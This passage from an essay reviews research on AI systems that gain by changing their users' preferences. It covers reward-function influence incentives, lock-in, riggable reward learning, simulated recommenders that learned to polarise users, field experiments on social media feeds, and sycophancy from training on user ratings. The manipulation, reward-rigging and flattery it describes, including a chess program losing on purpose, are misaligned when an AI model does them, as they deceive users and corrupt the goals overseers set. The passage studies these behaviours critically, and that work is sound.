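Even if the original Bob scored the first step at −1,000,000, influencing him would still give a higher total after about 11,000 steps. However strongly he objects, he scores only that first step, and the converted Bob scores all the rest.

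Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for finite cases with two reward functions, no chance events and a change that cannot be undone. If the best long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best one without it by any fixed margin, maximising real-time reward creates an influence incentive when the horizon is long enough. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he can change back, but the same arithmetic applies.

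Real-time reward is a common objective in practice. A recommender system trained by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error, is typically scored on clicks or similar behaviour as it happens. Each click depends on what the user is like at that moment, including any changes that earlier recommendations have caused in her.

### Whether the machine would be wrong to convert Bob

If the numbers are right, converting Bob produces more satisfaction than leaving him alone, so someone could argue that this is not a problem and that perhaps the machine ought to convert him. Carroll and colleagues answer that this argument needs two disputed assumptions: that the value of a stretch of life is the sum of the values of its moments, and that a satisfaction score of 100 means as much for the converted Bob as for the original Bob.

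The second assumption is especially hard to check, because each Bob would have a reason to exaggerate. If the original Bob knew how the machine added up its score, he could make his objection grow with the number of steps, so that influencing him would never raise the total. The converted Bob could then raise his own numbers, and neither would have a reason to stop.

The example also tests Russell's defence that a machine serving people's preferences would count their wish to remain independent. Bob has such a wish. Under his original reward function, he would not want to see conspiracy theories even if he became a conspiracy theorist. The machine counts this objection as the −100 and converts him anyway. For the defence to work, his objection would have to act as a veto or apply to every later step, and under real-time reward it does neither.

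Including Bob's condition in the description of the situation, as an engineer might suggest, doesn't help either. The ordinary MDP would apply again, with one reward function that takes his condition into account. But that function still needs a number for showing theories to a converted Bob, and someone has to decide which Bob supplies it. If the designers take the number from whichever Bob exists at the time, they have chosen real-time reward without discussing it.

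The calculation shows that a machine gains from changing its user, but it takes a further argument to show that the change is bad. In the personal trainer example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has energy, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100, and she approves of nudges even for times when she is tired. Bob's numbers are the same, yet many people would hope that the trainer nudges Diana and that the feed leaves Bob alone. Any rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

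### Scoring by the person's first preferences

If the trouble comes from letting the changed person judge, designers could have the original person judge everything. They would learn a reward function for the user at the start and then train the machine to maximise it over all later steps:

E[ R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₀(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ], added up over H steps

Carroll and colleagues call this the *initial reward*. If Bob starts with his original outlook, the machine never shows him conspiracy theories, however far ahead it plans. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him the theories, and to convert him back if he loses interest and wants the machine to stop. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Learning his preferences again every few months might not help, because if the machine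 has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he would ask to stay one.

This could happen with something as ordinary as a therapy chatbot. Suppose a chatbot has learned a reward function from the present views of its user, Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. If the developers train it over long simulated conversations to maximise that reward function, it may encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them without it.

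Both failures appear in the paper's variant of *Overcooked*, a computer game in which a human player and a robot make soup together. The player earns points for each dish, plus extra points that reflect how much she enjoys each task. She gets an extra θ for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents her tastes. A dish takes three onions and one plate, so if she delivers them all herself, she gets 3θ + (1 − θ), or 1 + 2θ, extra points. That is 1 point if she likes only plates (θ = 0) and 3 if she likes only onions (θ = 1). Doing a task makes her like it more, and each onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1.

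Suppose she starts out liking only plates. A robot that maximises her real-time reward can gain by blocking the plates until she gives up and starts on the onions, which she then comes to enjoy. A robot that maximises her initial reward instead gains by stopping her when she is about to bring back an onion from the far side of the kitchen, because she might acquire a taste for onions and deliver fewer plates. Both robots control what she gets to try without telling her anything false.

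Scoring an assistant by a person's initial preferences can also lead it to change those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He has done nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. If the assistant is scored by his initial ambition, its best policy is to get him writing and keep him at it. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates every further step −10. These new preferences don't affect the assistant's score. It gains from his writing poetry, and his dislike of poetry is a side effect.

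So an initial reward removes the gain from having a more easily satisfied judge. The machine still has other reasons to change the person, and it gains a new reason to prevent changes of mind that would get in its way. Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules, and each either risks harmful influence or makes the machine very cautious.

### Learning the goal while acting

Lock-in happens because the machine stops learning, so one remedy is to let it keep learning what the person wants while it acts. But if its actions affect what it learns, it can steer its learning towards a goal that is easy to achieve, as Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*.

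In one example, a child is deciding between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child can ask either the mother or the father, and will adopt whichever goal that parent recommends. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10 to a child who has adopted it, while medicine is worth 1. Whether the child can cheat depends on what the parents would say.

Suppose that both parents would give the same answer, and the child does not know which. Asking either one then reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call such learning *uninfluenceable*. In symbols, where h is everything the learner has done and observed and μ is one way the world might be,

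P(R | h) = P(R | μ₁) · P(μ₁ | h) + P(R | μ₂) · P(μ₂ | h) + …

The learner's experience tells it which world it is probably in, and the world alone determines the reward function R.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then pick a goal by picking a parent, and asking the mother is worth 10 instead of 1. Learning is *riggable* when, as here, the learner's policy changes the reward function it can expect to end up with. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this hardly counts as learning.

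Riggable learning can lead to choices that are worse under every goal the learner might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother also loses the child 1 point, whichever goal the child adopts. The child will still ask her, because it then adopts the banking goal and scores 9, whereas asking the father leads to the doctor goal and a score of 1. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both the banking goal (10 instead of 9) and the doctor goal (1 instead of 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can cause this kind of loss under some relabelling of its reward functions.

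Learning can also be unriggable and still open to influence. If the four combinations of parental answers are equally likely, each goal has a probability of one half, whichever parent the child asks. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still determines the result. In the paper's chess example, a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the learning is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program gains by making the swap.

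Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents in a small grid, where the agent could walk to either parent to ask, to some money (worth 10 points to a banker) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each move lost the agent 0.1 points, and the experimenters stipulated that the mother's answer was correct. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Until it asked, it gave each goal a probability of one half, so it valued going straight to the money at 4.9 points, which is half of 10 minus 0.1 for the move. By the correct goal, it earned −0.1. When the four combinations of the parents' answers were equally likely, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 points based on his answer, but averaged 2.45 when scored by the mother's.

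An assistant that asks its user what she wants is in a similar position to the child. It often has some control over when it asks, how it words the question and what she has experienced beforehand. If its designers treat her latest answer as the goal, it can change what it has to achieve by changing what she wants. It may even gain by not asking whether she still wants its suggestions, if it can predict that she will say no.

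The paper illustrates the difference with an envelope. A machine told to maximise the reward function sealed in an envelope an hour ago cannot change its goal, but one told to maximise whatever function will be in the envelope an hour from now can write that function itself. A person whose wants depend on how the machine treats her is like the second envelope. This creates a dilemma, because people want to be able to correct a machine while it is running, but Armstrong and colleagues think that any learning process that allows this will almost certainly be riggable.

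### Aiming at the preferences themselves

Russell reportedly replied that the machine should optimise people's actual preferences, not a proxy. Such a machine would seem to have no reason to tamper with those preferences. A small assistance game, in which the machine does not know the person's reward function, can test this.

Suppose a machine arranges a woman's evenings. She likes either films or walks, and the machine assigns equal probability to each. A film is worth 10 to her if she likes films, a walk is worth 6 if she likes walks, and the activity she doesn't like is worth nothing. The machine can ask her which she likes and arrange that, or it can keep praising films until she says she likes them, whether or not she does, and then arrange a film.

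Asking leads to an evening worth 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8. The value of pressing depends on what the machine's score measures and on whether pressing changes what she wants or only what she says.

| What the score measures | Ask her | Press her |
|---|---|---|
| What she says she wants | 8 | 10 |
| What she wants, if pressing changes only her words | 8 | 5 |
| What she wants at the time, if pressing makes her like films | 8 | 10 |
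| What she wanted at the start, if pressing makes her like films | 8 | 5 |

In the top row, her words are a proxy for her tastes, and the machine gains by corrupting it. In the next row, the assistance game, her reward function never changes. If the machine pressures her, her answer is useless as evidence and it has to guess, so half the time it arranges a film when she would rather walk. Tampering loses it 3 points. Russell's reply is correct here because the causal diagram has no arrow from the machine's action to her true tastes, so the machine can't raise its score by changing them.

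Even with fixed tastes, the machine has to interpret her answers correctly and recognise that she said "films" because it pressed her. If it takes her answer at face value whatever it did beforehand, its learning is riggable in the same way as the child's. Russell points out that in an assistance game, unlike in simpler kinds of preference learning, the machine's presence affects what the person does. But the machine then needs a good model of this effect.

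The argument fails in the third row, where pressing can change her tastes. The machine is still aiming at her preferences themselves rather than a proxy, and it scores 10 because she does like films now and does enjoy the evening. Russell's distinction between preferences and proxies does not separate this case from honest help, because both satisfy a real preference. The last row removes the gain by fixing the target at her original tastes, but this is the initial reward again, with its risk of lock-in. Someone still has to choose whether the machine should aim at her original preferences or her changed ones.

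Other features of the assistance game offer limited protection. Russell reports that the machine will generally avoid changing parts of the world if it is uncertain how a person values them. If it treated her tastes as one of those parts, it would have a reason to leave them alone. But this works only if its score depends on how she feels about having her tastes changed, and if that feeling survives the change. Similarly, the machine's willingness to let her switch it off protects her only as long as she wants to use the switch.

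Even if a person's preferences stayed fixed, a machine might not be able to aim at the preferences themselves. It has only an estimate based on the person's behaviour, and people often choose things as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a helpful assistant would look for a healthier ice cream, but one that misread her choice would keep cooking vegetables.

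Marklund and colleagues show that a slight mistake of this kind can have a large effect. In their model, a machine must pass through an unpleasant intermediate stage, worth −1, to reach a valuable goal. It then returns to a starting point that it usually takes a long time to leave. If the goal is worth 20 and each round trip takes about 100 steps, repeatedly going for the goal gives an average reward of about 0.2 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function mistakenly gives the intermediate stage a value of 1, a twentieth of the goal's. The machine does better under that function by staying there forever, since it gets 1 per step. Under the person's real preferences, this gives −1 per step, the worst possible average. The proof covers only this small model, and Marklund and colleagues expect real mistakes to be messier. But it suggests that even a close estimate of someone's preferences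 may still be a proxy that a strong optimiser can exploit.

### When changing the user pays

A machine gains from changing its user only if the change is possible and the reward lost while making it is less than the extra reward gained afterwards, within the horizon. Bob's conversion took one step, which is unrealistically fast. Suppose it took 30 steps, each worth −100 to the original Bob, and the other numbers stayed the same. Showing the theories throughout a horizon of H steps would then give a total reward of −3,000 + 100(H − 30), which exceeds 10H only when H is at least 67. A system that optimises only for the next click would not gain from converting Bob, but an assistant he used once a day would if its horizon were about ten weeks or longer.

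The gain must also last long enough. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the user gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, down past zero. Influence is the best policy if the machine plans for 6 to 15 steps, and doing nothing is best for shorter or longer horizons. So if the benefit wears off, a machine that plans far ahead may have less incentive to influence its user than one with a medium horizon.

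A system with a short horizon can still influence its user under the paper's broad definition. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but leaves the user less trusting later. A system that counts only the next click will select it and change her as a side effect, although it gains nothing from her loss of trust. A system with a long enough horizon would account for the later effects of that loss, but it could also gain from slower forms of influence, such as encouraging a habit that takes weeks to form.

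Finally, training has to find a policy that influences the user. A machine that learns by trial and error must try the actions that change the user, continue long enough for the benefits to arrive, and connect those benefits with its earlier actions. The agents in Armstrong and colleagues' grid took a random action about one time in ten and had only 36 situations to learn about, but they still learned slowly in one experiment. Changes in what real people want are small, appear late, and are hard to separate from the effects of everything else in their lives. But a feed that serves millions of people might detect a pattern too faint to show up in any one of them.

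### From incentive to behaviour

The definitions of an incentive all refer to best policies, but training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated setting. Carey and colleagues say that incentives predict behaviour only imperfectly, and only for a system that is "smart enough" to do what helps it. A system with a strong incentive to change its users may find a different way to score well. A system with no such incentive can still change them, as the machine that acts at random does by accident.

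Carroll and colleagues say it remains an open empirical question whether current recommender systems have learned to influence users in harmful ways over the long term. They note that clickbait and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users, are to be expected given the incentives in current training methods. This gives the theory some support, but both behaviours can earn a high score without changing what anyone wants. A language model might also learn flattery from the human writing it imitates, without being rewarded for it.

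## What recommender systems do to preferences

Russell claimed in 2019 that social media feeds change people, that the change makes their clicks easier to predict, and that the algorithms learned to cause this change because it raised their score. Researchers can use simulations to check whether a learning system would find such a strategy, because they write the rule by which simulated users change and can see the users' preferences at every step. But only experiments on real people can show whether people change by that rule.

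### Users who drift towards what is convenient

The 2022 paper *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* contains an especially detailed simulation. Carroll and colleagues represented each user's taste and each item of content as an angle on a circle. An item's worth to a user, which the paper calls *engagement*, is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste. It is 1 when the two match exactly, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. An ordinary recommender's score is the total engagement over all steps.

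At each step the recommender offers a *slate*, a mixture of content, and the user tends to pick something close to her taste. How reliably she does so depends on her taste, which is represented as an angle. Users near 270° choose most reliably, with a second, weaker peak in reliability near 80°. Reliable choosers produce more engagement, so the recommender benefits from having users near 270°. All the users start in a cluster around 130°.

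In simulations that use a version of Bernheim and colleagues' model, users' tastes drift towards convenient ones. The simulated users give 90% of the weight to their present taste and 10% to the taste they might adopt, and they expect the next slate of recommendations to resemble the current one. A recommender can therefore keep offering one kind of content until a taste for it looks convenient. This changes what the user expects the feed to contain, and that expectation then changes what she wants.

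Carroll and colleagues trained a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one, then trained a second version of each with a penalty for changing users' preferences. They averaged the results over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Total worth of the chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
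| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| The preferences a random feed would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum, as the paper reports it | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system got more engagement than the myopic one (7.49 against 5.71) but did much worse when judged by the users' initial preferences (−0.08 against 1.99). It had pushed most users to one part of the circle, far from where they began, where they chose more reliably. The myopic system pushed them the same way, though less strongly.

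This is very close to the strategy that Russell described in 2019, but Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward it. They made it possible for users to become reliable choosers, and they had users' preferences change by a rule that a recommender could exploit. They say that they chose this set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will have this property. The simulation therefore shows that a system can learn the strategy through ordinary training when the strategy exists, but not how often it exists.

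### A penalty for leaving "safe shifts"

Carroll and colleagues wanted to discourage such changes without having to define a bad one. They proposed naming a few *safe shifts*, meaning ways of changing that seem acceptable, and penalising a recommender for departing from them. The penalty is

D = E[ (x₀·u₀ − x₀·v₀) + (x₁·u₁ − x₁·v₁) + (x₂·u₂ − x₂·v₂) + … ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is her taste at that step, and vₜ is the taste she would have had under the safe shift. The product x·u measures how much someone with taste u values item x. The penalty is large when the user enjoys items she would not have enjoyed under the safe shift.

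The paper uses two safe shifts. One is no change, so v is always the user's initial taste. The other is the *natural preference shift*, which is how her taste would have changed without a recommender. Ideally, this would be how it would change if she could access and take in all content. Nobody can observe this, so the paper instead uses a feed that picks content at random.

The recommender then maximises its engagement minus both penalties, each multiplied by a weight, w₁ or w₂. Since engagement also appears inside D, this simplifies to

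(1 − w₁ − w₂) · (worth by present taste) + w₁ · (worth by initial taste) + w₂ · (worth by natural taste)

In the experiment all three counted equally, which corresponds to setting each weight to one third.

For example, suppose a recommender has moved a user from 130° to 270° and shows her an item at 270°. The item is worth 1 by her present taste but −0.77 by her initial taste. If a random feed would have taken her to 80°, the item is worth −0.98 by her natural taste, and the three values add up to −0.75. Suppose instead her taste is still at 130° and the recommender shows her an item at 110°. The three values are then 0.94, 0.94 and 0.87, which add up to 2.75. Engagement is slightly lower in the second case, but the penalised system gives that case a much higher score.

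With the penalty, the long-horizon system's sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, and its users stayed closer to both safe shifts. Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree. The penalised system was trained to maximise the sum, so the increase shows that the training worked, but not that the sum measures what is good for users.

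The penalty also doesn't measure preference change directly. If a user's taste moves from 130° to 90° and she picks an item at 110°, the item is worth the same to her before and after the change, so the penalty is zero despite the 40° shift. The penalty can also count against changes she would welcome, such as a new interest in astronomy that a random feed would never have given her. Carroll and colleagues accept that the method will penalise some harmless systems. The random feed is also a questionable baseline, because it moved the simulated users towards 80° and because a random sample of everything on a platform is not what someone would see if the platform did not exist.

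Real platforms cannot look up their users' tastes, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from slates and choices. They used 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for checking. When they trained recommenders on this model and tested them on the original simulated users, the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without. But the model's estimate for the unpenalised system was 7.17, more than twice the true figure. The model ranked the two systems correctly, but a designer who relied on it would have underestimated the harm. The method also requires an assumption about how choices reflect tastes, which would be hard to get right for real people.

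### Other simulated feeds

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) models a feed that recommends 30 posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. Each right-wing post she is shown raises her chance of clicking on left-wing posts, up to 75%. This rule simplifies a 2018 finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

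Showing a left-wing user only left-wing posts would get about 12 clicks. Even if the feed needed 16 right-wing posts to bring her to the limit, showing her left-wing posts for the remaining 14 would bring the total to 12.1 clicks. The system learned a strategy of this kind by trial and error. It first tested what the user liked, then showed her mainly opposing posts, and spent the second half of the session on posts from her own side. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and did not tamper with the centrist, whose clicks it could not raise this way. It used the same strategy on kinds of partisan users that were not in its training.

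Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the manipulative strategy with a simple rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whatever got the most clicks. The rule received similar rewards, yet repeated training kept producing the manipulative strategy. The comparison is imperfect because the rule's random phase also shows users some opposing posts, which polarises them a little by accident. Still, it suggests that a system may learn to change its users even when doing so gains little over a cruder method.

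Shortening the long horizon that seems responsible in both simulations may not be enough, because the training procedure can reintroduce it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender whose only task is to predict the next click. In its environment, showing users a type of article always increases their interest in it, and how much they use the service depends on how much they like the top article.

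Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method that trains 20 recommenders in parallel and, every ten steps, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each recommender still learns only from its immediate errors, but the replacement step favours those that have become accurate, including any that did so because their users had changed. Over 20 trials, this method produced more accurate predictions, faster and larger changes in users' interests, and a faster change in who used the service. It also caused more change than ordinary training at the same level of accuracy, but only above 60%.

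Krueger and colleagues stress that they designed this environment so that users change under either training method. The experiment therefore shows only that the training method can increase the change. An audience can also become more predictable without anyone's wants changing, because the unpredictable people can leave. After a few hundred steps in the experiment, nearly all the remaining users were typically of one type.

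A feed can narrow what people like even if it isn't rewarded for later effects. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model a user whose interest in an item typically goes up a little when she clicks on it and down a little when she ignores it. They prove that under fairly mild conditions like these, her interest will eventually become extreme in one direction or the other if the feed keeps showing her the item. They also compared five recommenders in a simulation of 5,000 steps, with five items shown at each step. The one that showed whatever the user currently liked best, with no planning, narrowed her interests faster than two standard learning algorithms that sometimes tried other items. Even random recommendations pushed her interests to extremes, though slowly.

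In Jiang and colleagues' model, a more accurate recommender can do more damage than a less accurate one, and the user's own reactions cause much of that damage. Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items so that the feed never has to repeat any item too often. Their model lets liking grow without limit, but people in the exposure experiments eventually tired of what they had seen too often.

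The four simulations also rest on different assumptions about how people change. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that seeing opposing views drives people away from them, while Krueger and colleagues assume that seeing anything makes people like it more. A feed that exploited the first rule would show people what they dislike, and one that exploited the second would show them more of the posts it was steering them to click on. Both rules cannot be true of the same person and the same post, so we cannot tell from the simulations what a real feed would learn to do.

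In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) simulates systems that designers deliberately reward for shifting users' political beliefs. Sparr says the thesis does not aim to prove that this is happening now, or even that current technology could do it.

### Why a real feed might not learn this

Sceptics of Russell's claim can accept all of this and still doubt that existing feeds have learned to change people. One reason is that noise makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose a heated political post gets 10 more clicks per hundred viewers than a calm one, and also makes viewers slightly more partisan, so that each of the next 100 posts gets 0.1 more clicks per hundred. The immediate and later effects add the same number of clicks in total. But the later effect on any one post is a hundred times smaller, and the data needed to detect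 an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so the system would need about 10,000 times as many observations to detect the later effect on a single post. A large platform has that much data, but for a long time the immediate effect will dominate what the system learns.

A related doubt is that the content that changes people may also attract more clicks right away. If extreme content does this, a system that optimized only for immediate clicks would promote it too. Evidence that a feed promotes extreme content, or even that the content makes people more extreme, would therefore not show that the feed promotes it *because* of the change. To show that, researchers would have to find out whether training would have produced the same feed if the change in people had brought no extra clicks.

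Kasirzadeh and Evans define this test precisely. A system exploits user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if its recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. In a simulation, researchers can switch that effect off and retrain the system. Nobody can do this with real people, though a platform might approximate it by training a second system on data that hides any link between a recommendation and the same user's later behaviour.

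The doubts are weaker because some feeds look more than one click ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook has begun to use reinforcement learning, and Carroll and colleagues describe work led by YouTube, Meta and others that has improved results on real platforms. One documented early use at Facebook was deciding which notifications to send, a much more limited task than changing anyone's politics. Still, the components of Russell's mechanism exist, so it is reasonable to look for its effects in people.

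### Ratings that follow the prediction

Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues ran three laboratory experiments for *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In the first two, participants rated a television programme immediately after watching it, but first saw the rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted they would give. The experimenters had set some of these predictions too high or too low. Participants' ratings moved towards the predictions, though the effect was weaker when they had reason to think the system unreliable. In the third experiment, which used jokes, larger distortions in the prediction produced larger shifts in the ratings.

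*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) describes recommendations as having a significant influence on both ratings and economic behaviour. This is some of the most direct evidence that a recommender can make people more predictable, because showing users a prediction makes it more likely to come true. A system scored on the accuracy of its predicted ratings would appear more accurate if users could see them.

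However, a rating given straight after a programme does not establish a lasting preference. The participant may be unsure whether the programme deserved three stars or four, and use the displayed number as a hint. The experimenters also chose the distortions, so these studies show that people can be influenced in this way but not that any system has learned to do it.

### Experiments on real feeds

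The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the usual algorithm for some users with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The three-month study covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Users with this feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But their views on political issues, feelings about the opposing party and political knowledge did not differ significantly from those of people who kept the algorithm.

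Two companion experiments, also lasting three months and with about 23,000 Facebook users each, made other changes to what people saw. In one, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes they had specified in advance (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). The other experiment removed reshared posts, which reduced people's knowledge of the news but did not detectably change their political opinions.

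Facebook adjusted its standard algorithm during the study as part of emergency measures around the election. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that the comparison group was therefore not using Facebook's usual feed. The study may understate how much difference the usual algorithm makes.

Critics have often accused YouTube of leading viewers to ever more extreme videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested this in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). Participants used a website that resembled YouTube and offered real YouTube videos about political issues such as gun control and the minimum wage. Some received balanced recommendations, while others received recommendations slanted to one side. The slant affected what people chose to watch, but had only limited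 effects on their policy views. Participants watched for only a short session, so the experiments provide little evidence about what years of viewing might do.

Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The extension moved posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party down for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more of them felt colder by a similar amount. The shift is small, but the researchers compared it to roughly three years of change in such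 feelings across the country.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 active US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their opinions moved a few percentage points in a conservative direction on several questions, including policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party identification and feelings about the two parties did not change significantly. Users who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change.

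The researchers attribute this asymmetry to the algorithm having led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Turning off the algorithm therefore does not restore what a user saw before. Her opinions may have persisted because her values had shifted, or only because the accounts she now followed kept supplying the same arguments. Finding out which would require restoring her old list of accounts as well.

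### What these experiments can miss

The experiments on Meta's platforms could detect a fairly small average change over three months, but nearly everyone in them had already used the algorithm for years. If its influence had built up slowly, three months without it might be too short for people to change back, so the two groups could look alike even though the algorithm had changed both. The result on X gives this worry some support, because turning the algorithm on had an effect that turning it off did not undo.

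Randomized experiments also cannot measure a change that reaches both groups. Politicians and publishers write for the algorithm, and users of either feed talk to each other and read the same newspapers. Suppose a feed made everyone 10 points more hostile by changing how politicians speak, and made its own users 1 point more hostile directly. An experiment that switched the feed off for some users would measure only the 1 point. Russell feared effects of the shared kind, such as a resurgence of fascism, so null results from individual users are weaker evidence against them than the large samples make them seem.

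Most of these experiments measured political opinions, which combine beliefs about the facts with wants about how things should be. Someone who gives immigration a higher priority after seven weeks on X may care about it more than before, or may believe that more people are crossing the border. The feeling scale in the reranking experiment comes closer to measuring liking, but people completed it during and just after ten days of altered feeds. None of the experiments tested whether feeds change everyday wants, such as a taste for short videos over long ones or for scrolling over going out, though these are arguably the wants that a system that maximises use is most likely to change. People spent less time on the chronological feed, but they may have found less there that they liked, without any change in what they wanted.

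### How the 2019 claim stands

Russell's claim that feeds change people has some support. On X, what a feed shows can slightly shift political feelings and opinions within days or weeks, although similar experiments on Facebook, Instagram and a copy of YouTube found little or no effect. His claim that feeds make people more predictable is almost untested outside the laboratory. None of the field experiments measured whether people's clicks became easier to predict, and the X result does not look much like what Russell described. If the feed had made people predictable by pushing each of them further in their own direction, left-wing users should have moved left. Instead, users moved right on average, which fits an algorithm that promotes conservative content for whatever reason.

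Predictability would also be hard to measure, because a feed with more data on a user will predict her clicks better even if she has not changed. A fair test would show the same posts to people who had used the algorithm for a long time and to similar people who had not, then train a fresh model on the same number of clicks from each group. If the model predicted the first group's clicks more accurately, the algorithm might have made those people more predictable.

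There is no public evidence that a deployed feed learned to change its users because doing so increased what it was trained to maximize. Systems did learn this in the simulations, but in environments designed to make it possible. In the reranking and YouTube experiments, and in the Facebook experiments that cut like-minded or reshared posts, researchers chose how to change what users saw. The studies of chronological feeds on Meta's platforms and on X compared existing feeds but did not examine why the algorithms had learned to rank posts as they did. Russell stated as fact what was then, and still is, a plausible hypothesis about these systems. His further suggestion that they could bring about the end of NATO goes well beyond this evidence.

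The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because few people have been able to look for it. Carroll and colleagues noted in a 2023 paper on manipulation that outsiders can hardly monitor a deployed recommender without its owner's permission, and that owners rarely give it for research that might embarrass them. Researchers can use a browser extension to reorder what people see without that permission, but only the platforms can at present run the test of retraining their algorithms with the later effects on users removed.

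## What conversational assistants do to their users

Developers of recommender systems mostly infer from clicks whether users are satisfied. Developers of conversational assistants can also ask users directly, for instance with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Once these ratings are used in training, the kinds of replies that earn a thumbs-up become more common, including those that earn it by changing the user.

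### How approval enters training

Developers first train a large language model (LLM) to imitate a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last step for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using *reward signals*, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of response more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

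Approval can come from paid annotators or from users. Annotators compare responses, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a *preference model*, to predict which response people would prefer. They then use its predictions as a reward signal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that companies are also interested in users' own ratings because they are free, reflect satisfaction and therefore revenue, and allow more personal replies.

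Personalised replies also make it riskier to train on users' ratings. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so training can only favour replies that work on annotators in general. But when a user has told the assistant about herself, training can favour replies that work on people like her.

A user rates a reply after reading it, so her rating reflects her beliefs and wants at that point, which the reply may have changed. In DR-MDP terms, this is real-time reward. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the reply helped her get what she already wanted, persuaded her of something false, or gave her a new want.

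The effect depends on how much weight users' ratings carry. Suppose a woman asks whether to send her landlord an angry email. A balanced reply scores 0.8 on the company's other signals and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up a fifth of the total, the balanced reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up half, the flattering reply does, 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering reply scores higher whenever ratings make up more than a third of the total, so a company can start rewarding flattery just by changing the weights.

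### Training on simulated users

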